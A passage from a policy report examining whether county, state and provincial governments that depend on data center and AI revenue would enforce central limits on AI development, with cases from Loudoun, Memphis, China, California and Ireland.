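Many things could delay this revenue. A construction delay of six to twelve months would cut 2028 revenue from $33.3 million to $3.9 million, and longer delays would put off any large increase until 2030. Yet supervisors were already asking whether to commit the money to salaries and building plans. A county that makes such commitments early depends on the industry before receiving most of the revenue, and has a reason to speed up permits.

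### Why the revenue swings

Stafford's forecast dips slightly in 2035 because Virginia counties tax the servers inside a data center as well as the land and building, and a server is worth much less after a few years.

Suppose a county taxes servers at Loudoun's rate of $4.15 per $100 of assessed value, and assesses them at 50 percent of their price in the first year, then 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent (invented percentages). A company that installs $1 billion of servers pays $20.75 million in the first year and $4.15 million in the fifth. If it installs another $1 billion every year, by the fifth year the county is taxing 150 percent of one year's purchases and collecting $62.25 million a year. If the company then stops buying, there are no new servers to assess at 50 percent, so the next year the county taxes only 100 percent of one year's purchases and collects $41.5 million, a third less,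 even though every building is still open.

Taxes on land and buildings are steadier, so real budgets swing less than in this example. But the example shows why Loudoun has had to keep approving data centers to maintain its revenue, and why Denton's mayor, Chris Watts, warned of a "seesaw effect" after a good year. A data center county's revenue also depends on what companies choose to buy, whereas a coal county could at least estimate how much coal it had left.

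Loudoun County has begun to prepare for a decline in data center revenue. It has created a stabilization fund, mostly from data center taxes, to cover unexpected shortfalls. It also plans to spend more of its data center money on construction it would otherwise have borrowed for. Local taxes will supply $1.25 billion of its six-year building program, up from $903 million in an earlier one. A county can postpone a road more easily than it can stop paying teachers, so losing the revenue would do less harm if the money was going to construction.

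### Why a state can lose money while a county gains

The taxes a county can collect from data centers depend on state law (National Association of Counties, *Counties face tax structure question on data centers*, 2026). Many states waive their own taxes to attract data centers but let local governments tax the property.

In Texas, qualifying data centers pay no state sales tax, normally 6.25 percent, on their servers, cooling equipment or electricity. If a company bought $1 billion of servers for a site in Denton, the state would forgo $62.5 million. At the city's proposed property tax rate of about 55 cents per $100, Denton would collect up to $5.5 million in the first year and less in each later one. The county and school district would tax the same servers. The city would therefore gain from a purchase that costs the state more than ten times as much in the first year.

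Texas's tax exemption for data centers has cost far more than legislators expected. It cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022 and at least $1.3 billion this year, according to Texas Public Radio's *Texas is giving data centers more than $1 billion in tax breaks*. About three years ago, the state comptroller estimated that it would cost $180 million over the 2027–28 budget period. The estimate is now $3.2 billion, and some legislators want to limit or repeal the exemption.

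The industry replies that data centers pay other taxes and would go elsewhere without the tax break. A study it commissioned put those other state and local taxes at $3.2 billion in Texas in 2024. Nathan Jensen, who studies economic development at the University of Texas, argues that the state would be better off even if it lost half the investment, as long as it taxed the other half in full. He may be right about the state's budget, but a county that lost its data center would get no share of the gain.

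Virginia has the same conflict. Its exemption costs $1.6 billion a year, and legislators called a special session in 2026 to consider phasing it out. Loudoun and Prince William alone expect to collect about $1.85 billion between them, which is hard to reconcile with opponents' claim that data center exemptions cost much more than the property taxes data centers pay. A better argument for repeal is that the state bears the cost while a few counties receive most of the money. Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate* quotes a Louisa County official named Williams, who said that data center taxes could exceed the county's whole operating budget "if the General Assembly doesn't screw this up".

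Illinois has gone further. In February 2026, its governor announced a two-year suspension of the state's tax break for data centers because of concern that they were raising residents' energy bills. States that lose sales tax revenue by subsidizing the industry may therefore be more willing than counties to restrict it.

### Gas turbines in Memphis

xAI's gas turbines in Memphis, Tennessee, are the main case so far in which a local regulator had to apply a national rule to an AI company. The Clean Air Act requires large new sources of pollution to get a permit before construction. In Memphis, the Shelby County Health Department issues those permits and inspects the sites, so enforcement is delegated, as it was for the steel plants.

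In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, turned a former appliance factory in southwest Memphis into a data center called Colossus. The local grid could not supply enough power at first, so the company brought in gas turbines on trailers and ran them without permits. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and the neighborhoods nearby already had heavy industry.

The health department said the turbines were temporary and mobile, and so exempt as long as none stayed in one place for more than 364 days. xAI said it was complying with the law and promised to install pollution controls on the turbines it kept. City leaders emphasized the investment, and Memphis set aside a quarter of the property tax it received from xAI for neighborhoods within five miles of the site.

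The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represented local opponents, argued that no exemption covered turbines of this size and that together they were one large source of pollution. In spring 2025 it photographed 35 turbines from the air. The mayor said that only 15 were running and that xAI was storing the others, but thermal images showed heat coming from at least 33. In June the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue xAI under the Clean Air Act. On July 2 the health department issued a permit for 15 turbines totaling 247 megawatts, valid until January 2027.

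The city tested the air at several sites and reported no dangerous pollution levels. The law center objected that the tests had left out ozone, the main ingredient of smog, and that the city had put the monitors in the wrong places. In January 2026 the EPA stated in a new national rule that portable turbines don't count as "nonroad engines", the category this kind of exemption depends on. That supports the opponents' reading of the law, though the turbines had by then been running for more than a year.

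Revenue probably doesn't explain the health department's leniency well. The turbines were running before xAI had paid Memphis a full year's property tax, and the city's budget did not depend on that tax. Officials may have wanted future revenue, or the prestige of hosting one of the world's largest AI computers. They may instead have believed the exemption applied, and no public evidence rules that out. As in Colorado's cannabis market, the permissive decision preceded the revenue.

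The company also had the option of operating in Mississippi. For its second data center in the area, it set up turbines just across the state line in Southaven, where the state regulator also let them run as temporary equipment without a permit. If Shelby County had been stricter, some of the pollution might have moved a few miles south.

Outsiders did much of the detection in Memphis. Like the satellite maps in Colombia, the Southern Environmental Law Center's aerial pictures showed people outside the local government what its officials had not reported. A large AI site is easy to photograph, but the pictures could show only that the turbines were running. The county was the first to decide whether the turbines legally needed a permit.

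### Places that refuse

In 2026, the counties with the most data centers were among the more prominent places to turn new ones away, so local governments do not always protect the industries that fund them.

Loudoun had treated data centers much like office buildings for about 25 years, so companies could build them on suitable land without a vote by the county's supervisors. In March 2025 the supervisors voted 7–2 to end this, according to D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom*, though projects already under way kept their rights. On November 17, 2026, they voted 7–1, with one abstention, to pause decisions on new data centers and substations. The twelve-month pause was backdated to September 15, according to ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок*, a Russian report that relays Datacenter Dynamics. Local television called it a ten-month pause because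 about ten months remained after the vote.

County supervisors will generally put off final votes on data center applications, though developers can still apply and county staff can still review the applications, according to Business News This Week's *Northern Virginia's Data Centre Boom Faces Power and Planning Challenges* (2026). The deferral could affect 33 applications. It doesn't cover projects that staff can approve without a vote, or land in the Route 28 tax district.

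Loudoun's refusals could also be expensive. The county's attorney warned the supervisors that Virginia law allows local moratoria only in narrow circumstances. Maryland counties have more freedom, according to *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), a note by the law firm Venable on the region around Washington. FOX 5 DC's *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* reports that two companies have sued over projects the county rejected shortly before the pause. They want a combined $344 million, about a quarter of the county's annual data center revenue. One of them, Quantum Park, says that county staff had found no outstanding issues and recommended approval. Even if both suits fail, other counties will notice the risk of being sued.

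Prince William County has also turned against new data center projects. In July its supervisors unanimously rejected a plan covering nearly 2,000 acres (WTOP News, *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*, 2026). In September they voted unanimously to end automatic approvals for data centers (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

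Places with little data center revenue also paused new data centers. Beaufort County, North Carolina, adopted a one-year moratorium by 6 votes to 1. The dissenter, Hood Richardson, said a single data center could cut homeowners' property taxes by 10 percent, according to Public Radio East's *Beaufort County approves one-year moratorium on data center developments* (2026). In Maryland, Prince George's County paused permits in September 2025 and adopted a two-year moratorium in July 2026. Montgomery, Frederick and Baltimore counties paused new projects as well.

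Stafford County has approved five data center campuses but has begun to oppose others. In November 2026 its planning commission voted 4–3 to recommend rejecting 11 applications on about 1,400 acres, although the applicant estimated that the projects would pay about $193 million a year once complete (Potomac Local, *Stafford Planning Commission recommends denial of 11 data center applications*, 2026). That is more than the county expects from all five approved campuses together. Members who voted against the projects cited the loss of forest and farmland. In early December the supervisors rejected a data center for the first time, the smaller Potomac Creek project, according to *Stafford BOS Records First Data Center NO Vote, Denies Potomac Creek Applications* (2026) by Eastland, a local environmental activist who welcomed the result.

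Some counties that already depend on data center revenue also refuse new data centers, for several possible reasons. People who live near data centers complain about noise, power lines and rising electricity bills, and a county that collects a lot of data center tax has many such neighbors. A retired teacher in Loudoun told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property tax to stop the construction. A county that gets a large share of its taxes from one industry may also worry about what happens when that industry shrinks, as Briskman argued. And one more data center may matter less to a county that already has 250.

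The opposite argument is that refusing data centers only sends the revenue elsewhere. Williams, the Louisa County official, said that if his county turned them down, neighboring Goochland or Hanover would take them. Researchers tested this race-to-the-bottom argument on coal states. It probably persuades fewer counties when their neighbors are refusing too, and the spread of moratoria around Washington is some evidence that restraint can also spread.

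These votes apply only to new buildings, however. Loudoun's existing data centers can keep operating and replacing their servers, so the pause costs the county little at first. The pause is good evidence that a county that depends on data centers will forgo extra revenue, but much weaker evidence that it would help shut down facilities that already pay for its schools. The votes also followed local opinion, and no national government had ordered them. A county enforcing an unpopular central limit on an industry that funds it would have to act without local support.

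### Local support for AI in China

Unlike Loudoun, which takes in money from the industry, Chinese local governments often pay to attract AI companies. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) reports that Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and many provinces offer subsidies, tax breaks and grants for AI research. These governments have also set up technology parks where companies and universities work together.

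Public bodies also invest in AI companies. Cheng and Lim studied company documents and contracts and found that the state usually holds a minority stake and influences strategy through board seats or preferred shares, while the founders run the business. A government with such a stake gains when the company grows, somewhat as a township gained from a mine it owned, but it has much less control than the township did. Cheng and Lim described these ties but did not measure their effects, so their study can't show whether a stake makes a government more lenient.

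Local governments help data centers most directly by making their electricity cheaper. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that local subsidies were cutting the energy bills of some of China's largest data centers by up to half, in provinces including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia. Trivium China's *How China’s AI infrastructure push supports its drive for tech self-sufficiency* explains that the subsidies followed complaints from technology companies about Chinese chips, most of which use more power than Nvidia's for the same work. If a Chinese system needs twice as much electricity as an Nvidia one, halving the price makes the two bills equal.

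A local government that gives data centers grants and discounted power may lose money on them in the short run. It may expect taxes later, but its officials could also benefit from a local AI industry that impresses their superiors, as in the Xiao Yi case. If so, a central limit on data centers would threaten the officials' careers more than the local budget.

### The bar on foreign chips

Also in November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told data centers with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips in new projects. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and the authorities would decide case by case on projects that were further along. Trivium China notes that most Chinese data centers take some state money, so the rule covers nearly all of them except those a few private companies build for themselves.

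Little is publicly known about compliance up to December 2026. Beijing didn't publish the guidance, so outsiders have no list of affected projects to compare with what was later installed. Fewer Nvidia chips in Chinese data centers wouldn't prove that local governments enforced the guidance, because American export controls also restrict supply.

The 30 percent threshold gives local governments a way around the rule. A city that wants to keep the Nvidia chips in a project can report it as 35 percent complete and ask for individual treatment, much as officials in Ordos raised a mine's permitted capacity to keep it off the closure list. Disputing a completion percentage would be harder for an inspector than noticing that a site is full of foreign chips.

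However, cities have less reason to resist this restriction than coal counties had. A data center that changes its chips still opens and counts toward local growth, and it may qualify for cheap power. In the decision rule, the local loss L is small, and the subsidy to the company reduces it further. If the bar on foreign chips has worked, that would therefore be weak evidence that local governments would enforce a limit on the amount of computing.

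### Limits on surplus data centers

China's effort to stop the building of surplus data centers is a closer test, because Beijing is asking local governments to give up projects. Beijing had earlier encouraged much of this building. In 2022 it named eight national computing hubs, several of them in western provinces with spare power. Local governments and companies then built AI data centers faster than they found customers, and Reuters reported in July 2025 that many were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

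That month Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. According to Reuters, the central planning agency had by then begun a national assessment of data centers. It had also barred local governments from taking part in small data center projects and set stricter conditions for projects approved after March 20, 2025, including evidence that they had electricity and would be used.

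Reuters also counted more than 100 canceled data center projects over the previous 18 months, compared with 11 in 2023. Many were probably canceled because half-empty data centers lose money rather than to comply with the new conditions, since most of those 18 months came before the conditions took effect. It is also easier to report a canceled project than to empty an idle building, and the count doesn't include projects that local governments renamed or merged into larger ones.

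Officials also had reason to doubt how firmly Beijing meant the limits. In November 2025, the same week as the reports on chips and power subsidies, the industry minister promised a new plan to spread AI through manufacturing. A provincial official who wanted one more data center could present it as support for that plan. To find out whether the limits worked, researchers would need to compare approvals before and after March 2025 in provinces that subsidize the industry to different degrees. They would also need to check with satellite images or electricity data whether the canceled sites stayed empty.

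## Enforcing limits on AI development through local governments

As of December 2026, no national government seems to have capped, licensed or paused the training of advanced AI models. China sets conditions on new data centers, and the United States restricts which chips foreign buyers can get, but neither policy limits what a developer trains on the chips it already has. The closest laws, in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union, mainly require developers to assess risks and disclose safety plans and incidents.

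### What exists, and who enforces it

| Law | Main duties | Who can fine a developer | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety plan, report serious incidents | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from January 2027 | Much the same | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Much the same, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
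| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Document the model; assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful ones | European Commission, since August 2026 | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

In July 2026, Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI safety law and the first to make developers hire an independent auditor (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It copied its fines from New York (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A $3 million fine is at most 0.6 percent of a year's revenue for these developers, and 0.015 percent for one with $20 billion. The EU's fine of 3 percent of revenue would cost the $20 billion developer $600 million.

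In all three states only the attorney general can seek these fines, although the Illinois emergency management agency shares oversight, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, notes that California also lets employees sue if a developer punishes them for reporting dangers. That could help with detection, because employees who know about a violation can report it even if the state is unwilling to look for it.

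The states wrote these laws themselves, so they are not central restrictions. When California's attorney general enforces California's rule, there is no central government whose instructions the state might evade. The US federal government has mostly opposed state limits on AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order that directed the Justice Department to form a team to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money.

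Some states weakened or dropped AI legislation under federal pressure. In May 2026, while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over Colorado's 2024 AI law, the state replaced it with a weaker one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. In Utah, a bill much like California's law cleared a House committee with no opposing votes. The White House then wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to try again, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

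The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. As introduced in July 2026, it would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, is rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive. The new version still deals with disclosure and audits, and wouldn't limit training.

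### How much California relies on AI income

California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, so its attorney general enforces an AI law against companies whose employees pay a good deal of the state's income tax. Nobody measures AI income separately. The nearest estimate comes from the Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on the budget. It found that employees' stock pay at large technology companies accounts for about 10 percent of the income tax that employers withhold from wages, or roughly $10 billion a year, up from a little over 6 percent three years earlier.

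The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Initial Comments on the Governor's May Revision* (2026) put income tax revenue at $152.4 billion and corporation tax revenue at $45.3 billion in fiscal year 2025–26. The $10 billion is about 6.6 percent of income tax revenue, or 5 percent of the two combined. Loudoun County gets a far larger share of its revenue from data centers.

The estimate is too high in one respect, because it counts all stock pay at companies such as Apple, much of whose business is not AI. But it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose shares did not trade publicly when the office did the analysis, and the profits investors make by selling shares. The California Department of Finance's *May Revision* (2026) estimates that such capital gains reached 8 percent of all personal income in 2025, a level the state had seen in only three other periods in 30 years.

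Another measure of the state's exposure is how much it would lose in a crash. *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), from the Legislative Analyst's Office, describes the AI-driven rise in share prices as a probable speculative bubble. Its main forecast is a deficit of about $15 billion in 2028–29, and CalMatters' *Becerra faces a $2 billion budget deficit as potential AI bust looms* (2026) reports that a crash would raise this to about $35 billion. The extra $20 billion is about a tenth of the income and corporation tax that the office had forecast in May for that year.

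A tenth of revenue is enough to affect decisions. California would have to undo nearly every expansion of services since 2019 to close even a $15 billion gap with cuts. Its 2026 budget already used money from the AI boom to delay cuts to health care. In CalMatters' *California tax revenue getting a boost from AI boom*, an economist at Chamber of Progress, a think tank that technology companies fund, argues that the state's "social safety net depends on a healthy tech industry".

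The state may also have windfalls to protect. Sisney's *"Upside" and "downside" for May Revision estimates* quotes the state's budget summary, which lists stock market listings by SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as possible sources of extra revenue. But not every limit on AI would threaten revenue the way a stock market crash would. A $1 million fine for a missing safety report would hardly move a share price, so the state has little fiscal reason to avoid enforcing its existing law, though it would have a much stronger reason to resist a pause.

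If dependence has influenced California so far, it probably did so when the state wrote the law. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and a year later he signed the weaker law. In his veto message he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He also argued that the bill regulated models by their size instead of the risk of their uses, so the veto doesn't prove that he was protecting revenue.

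Two features of these laws reduce the risk of lenient enforcement. All three states elect their attorneys general separately, so the official who decides whether to sue doesn't have to balance the budget. The laws also overlap, whereas usually only one county enforced the rules at a coal mine. As Crowell & Moring points out, each law covers any developer whose models people in the state can use, wherever the developer is. If California were lenient with a company in San Francisco, Illinois could still act against it for breaking Illinois law.

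### Ireland and European data protection law

The European Union did the opposite with personal data and gave one country the leading role in each case. National regulators enforce the EU-wide General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. A company that operates across Europe deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main European office. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland.

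Ireland relies heavily on a few multinational companies. Corporation tax brought in about 27 percent of its tax revenue in 2023, and ten corporate groups paid just over half of that, or about 14 percent of all Irish tax. The tax authority doesn't name them, but analysts generally believe that Apple and Microsoft are among the largest. The national government depends on these companies, but the data protection regulator doesn't depend on them for its own budget, which the government sets.

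The Irish regulator prepares a draft decision in each case and sends it to its counterparts in other countries. If they object and the regulators can't agree, the European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the national regulators, makes a binding decision. The table compares what Ireland proposed in four of these disputes with the fine it later imposed.

| Case | Irish proposal | Final fine |
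|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach (2020) | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
| WhatsApp, lack of openness with users (2021) | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, legal basis for targeted advertising (January 2023) | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Facebook, transfers of data to the United States (May 2023) | No fine | €1.2 billion |

In the advertising case, the Irish regulator and the board disagreed about more than the amount. The regulator had accepted that Facebook's contract with its users could justify targeted advertising, and the board ruled that it could not. The board also told the regulator to investigate further. The regulator sued to overturn that instruction and lost in January 2025.

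This looks like what we'd expect from a government protecting its tax base, but the regulator can reasonably point to its limited resources and slow procedures. In 2014 it had about 30 staff and a budget of €1.9 million, and it then became responsible for many of the largest companies in the world. By 2021 its budget was ten times as large, but still tiny compared with those companies' legal budgets. Irish law also requires it to give a company several chances to respond, and the GDPR set no common deadline for investigations. The EU adopted one only in late 2025, giving most cross-border investigations 15 months to finish.

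Resources and procedure explain slow decisions better than they explain small fines. Once the Irish regulator has investigated WhatsApp, proposing a fine of €225 million takes no more staff than proposing €50 million. A small regulator might propose less because it fears losing in court, and in 2021 nobody knew how large a fine the courts would allow. But Luxembourg, another small country that hosts multinationals, fined Amazon €746 million that July.

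The government's behavior is better evidence of what Ireland feared losing. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland argued in court for eight years that Apple didn't owe the money, and lost in September 2024. A desire for immediate revenue can't explain why a government would refuse €13 billion. Ireland may have refused it to keep attracting investment from companies like Apple, although it also argued that the Commission had no right to interfere with its tax decisions.

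The regulator's later fines are harder to reconcile with Ireland's dependence on corporation tax. It fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024, Meta €251 million that December and TikTok €530 million in May 2025, and its counterparts raised no objection to any of the three decisions. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, one of Ireland's largest taxpayers, so the regulator was not sparing the largest taxpayers. The fines rose even though corporation tax receipts kept growing and Ireland's dependence on them did not fall.

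The regulator may have become tougher because it had more staff, because earlier cases had settled the law, or because it had learned that its counterparts would review every large decision. In the decision rule, p is close to 1 for a fine that is too low, since the draft goes to regulators in countries that don't collect the company's tax. It is much lower for a case the regulator never opens. Large fines therefore show that the review worked on the decisions it covered, but they provide little evidence about complaints that went nowhere.

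### The EU's different choice for AI

Under the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, national authorities supervise most AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, through its AI Office. Lawmakers had already given the Commission the main role in supervising the largest online platforms in the Digital Services Act of 2022, possibly in response to Ireland's experience.

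The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Its developer must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine the model, and order the developer to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

The EU AI Act's rules apply to models that a developer offers in the EU, wherever it trained them, and the Commission can test a model over the internet. Enforcement therefore doesn't require an Irish inspector to enter a data center, and a member state that wanted to protect a developer would have nothing to delay or falsify. The drawback of this design is that the Act doesn't limit training as such. A company that trained a dangerous model in Texas and never offered it in Europe would largely escape it.

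Member states can still influence the rules before they become law. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France and Germany each had a promising developer at the time, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Act passed with binding rules, but as in California, the home governments of AI companies tried to influence the text. The Commission also has its own interests, since it wants Europe to build large AI data centers and has promised public money for them.

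### Would Chinese local governments undermine a treaty?

Delegated enforcement would face its hardest test under an international agreement. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes a 20-year ban on building superintelligence, with licenses for models above a certain size and a national regulator in each country. One objection is that in China, local governments would do much of the daily enforcement, and their leaders are promoted for delivering growth, investment and prestige.

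On this argument, a city or province with a leading AI developer would treat it as a regional champion. Officials would help shape its safety assessments, filter what reached the national regulator and delay inspections. Local governments near Beijing similarly underreported pollution from their industries in the 2010s. A treaty would also rely on cloud companies to identify their customers and shut down forbidden work, and on chip makers to build in safeguards. Those companies have local patrons too, so enforcement could fail in the same way. Suggested remedies include international inspectors and a larger role for the central government.

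In *Techno-Federalism*, the legal scholar Jason Jia-Xi Wu gives a related account of current Chinese AI policy. He describes a system in which superiors set targets for officials and judge whether they meet them, with little regard to how. Officials therefore have a reason to satisfy Beijing and a lot of freedom in how they do it. Beijing can suspend or amend any local policy. Wu argues that it has always had the authority to control local governments but has lacked the capacity to do so effectively.

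Wu adds that technology companies use their influence over local governments to exploit gaps in regulation. His most concrete evidence is about courts, where local governments control judges' salaries and appointments. A study he cites, by Angela Zhang, found that a single internet court in Hangzhou, where the online retailer Alibaba is based, handled about 94 percent of China's e-commerce cases from 2019 to 2021. The court held Alibaba's shopping site liable in only 1 percent of them and upheld the platforms' own rules and penalties in more than 98 percent.

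Those numbers are hard to interpret. Users agree to a platform's rules when they sign up, and Chinese law treats such rules as binding, so a court with no local loyalties might also have ruled for the platforms most of the time. One court heard 94 percent of the cases, which leaves few from other courts for comparison.

Wu's examples of local freedom in AI are mostly about promoting the industry, which Beijing also wants. A province that subsidizes a laboratory in a way Beijing didn't plan still serves the national goal. The evidence on whether a province would hide a laboratory from a national ban comes from other industries.

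Some of that evidence supports the treaty objection. Before automatic monitors were installed, cities hid about a third of their particle pollution, and Fuzhou disguised a large computing site with a label that officials thought Beijing would like. Xiao Yi had the company stage performances for visiting officials, much as the objection predicts for a regional champion. But Bitcoin mining was legal when Fuzhou did this. After Beijing ordered the provinces to end it in 2021, the four main mining provinces acted within weeks, and three of them clearly used less electricity afterwards.

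Central inspection teams are also less effective than the objection implies. In the study of coal power plants, pollution returned to its earlier level about two months after the inspectors left. A 20-year treaty would need permanent inspectors. That seems more feasible for AI than for coal, since Wu counts about 50 companies developing AI models in China, compared with 74,000 coal mines operating there in 1997. Beijing could assign permanent staff to each company, provided that the staff came from outside the company's home province. The deaths in state mines under native vice governors suggest that this condition matters.

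China's present rules don't meet this condition. Before a company offers a chatbot to the public, it must register the model with the national internet regulator, whose provincial office does the first review. This system mainly regulates the chatbot's public output. If Beijing licensed model training the same way, officials in the developer's province would be the first to review the application.

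The objection also applies to the United States. Shelby County let xAI run gas turbines without permits, and an American state could openly refuse to help with a treaty limit. Other countries in the treaty might find an open refusal easier to deal with than falsified reports. They would know that Washington had to send its own inspectors, whereas if a Chinese city falsified its reports, Beijing and its treaty partners might both believe that the limit was working.

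### What carries over from coal

The most important difference is the small number of sites. A large training run needs thousands of expensive chips working together, so only a few dozen companies can attempt one, and they use a limited number of large buildings. This advantage could shrink, because developers already train some models across several data centers at once. If splitting the work comes to add little cost, a limit would have to cover many smaller sites.

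Electricity use helps less than it seems to. Suppose a chip such as Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, which is 40 percent of its maximum. To complete 10^26 operations in 100 days (8.64 million seconds), a developer would need

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 29,000 chips.

A training run at the threshold in California's law would draw about 40 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including the rest of the server and cooling. That is about a fifth of the power drawn by the 160,000 machines in Fuzhou, which the same kind of estimate puts at about 208 megawatts. Beijing doesn't seem to have learned what those machines were from electricity records. A run at the EU's threshold would need only about 4 megawatts over the same period as the California one. Newer chips would need less power for either run.

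A power meter also can't show what a data center's chips are doing. A coal mine that draws power is probably pumping or digging, but a data center that draws 40 megawatts might be training a model, answering customers' questions or processing bank payments. Only one of these uses may need a license, and an inspector needs the operator's records or access to the machines to tell them apart.

Governments could control AI chips much more easily than coal. A farmer could reopen a coal pit with simple tools, but most advanced AI chips come from a few designers and a few factories, chiefly those of TSMC in Taiwan. A central government can restrict chips at the factory or the border without relying on county governments. These restrictions don't affect chips already in use, and they depend on the central government's willingness to enforce them.

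Two examples from American export controls, neither involving a local government, illustrate the second problem. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by May 2026, though none had shipped by then. At 29,000 chips per run, that would be enough for about 30 simultaneous runs of 10^26 operations. Department agents had also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, over suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, the case went to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department said it had followed proper procedure, and it added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies in November 2026.

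Computing work can also move more easily than a mine or a mining machine. Bitcoin miners who left Sichuan for Texas had to ship their machines, while an AI developer can rent chips in another country and send its data over the internet. Chinese developers used restricted chips in foreign data centers this way, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close the loophole.

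A county taxes servers and buildings regardless of what the servers do. If a developer moves a training run abroad and the data center finds other customers, much as owners of Ethereum mining machines switched to other currencies in 2022, the county loses almost nothing. If the company stops buying new servers because it can't train on them, the county's revenue falls within a few years.

The last difference, which makes AI harder to limit, is that the leading AI companies are the ones central governments most want to succeed. When Beijing closed small mines in 1998, it gained from enforcement because it was protecting its own large mines. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, President Trump lobbied the board to bring him back, and it did. Inspectors in China had the least lasting effect on power plants that answered to the central government. A limit on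 AI would fall mostly on companies with that kind of protection, and a county that didn't fully enforce it might correctly guess that the central government didn't mind.

### Three invented restrictions

Under the decision rule, a local government enforces when p × F + T is greater than L. This rule can show where local governments would matter. The table uses invented numbers for a country such as China, where the center can punish local officials. The penalty F is always 50, and there is no compensation T.

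| Restriction | Local loss L | Chance of being caught p | p × F | Does the local government enforce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on new data centers, center decides what counts | 20 | 0.8 | 40 | Yes |
| Cap on new data centers, county decides what counts | 20 | 0.3 | 15 | No |
| License for large training runs, county with the data center | 1 | 0.05 | 2.5 | Yes |
| License for large training runs, developer's home city | 20 | 0.05 | 2.5 | No |
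| Shutdown of an operating site | 100 | 0.95 | 47.5 | No |
| Three-month pause at the same site | 5 | 0.95 | 47.5 | Yes |

#### A cap on new data centers

Suppose a national government limits the total power of new data centers and gives each region a share. Local governments would normally issue the land and building permits, and local inspectors would check what a company had built. Local officials would have a reason to be lenient, because a new site brings revenue. But a local government would lose less by refusing a new site than by closing one that already funds its schools, because it has not begun to spend the new site's revenue.

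The central government can easily detect data centers if it defines what counts as one and does its own checks, because construction takes many months and is visible by satellite. Letting counties decide which projects count is risky. A county could classify a data center as an office park, or report a project as far enough along to be exempt. Once the county has issued a permit, the building is legal, so inspectors have fewer violations to find. When Beijing let provinces approve coal power plants, they could legally approve more of them, and approved capacity roughly tripled.

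Even if local governments enforced a cap on buildings, a company could replace the chips in an existing building with faster ones and do far more training with the same power. Counties would welcome this, since they collect more tax on new servers than on old ones.

In the United States, F would be zero for a state or county that declined to help. The federal government could still ban the construction and fine the builder directly. It would need its own inspectors, but this seems realistic because there would be few sites to visit. Companies that need bank loans and federal contracts are also unlikely to build a large site illegally in plain view.

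#### A license for large training runs

Requiring a national license to train a model with more than 10^26 operations would depend least on local governments. The national regulator would judge applications, inspect developers, and look for unlicensed runs using chip sales records, reports from cloud companies and tips from employees. Local police might help with a search, and a local power company might supply data, but a county building inspector would have no useful role.

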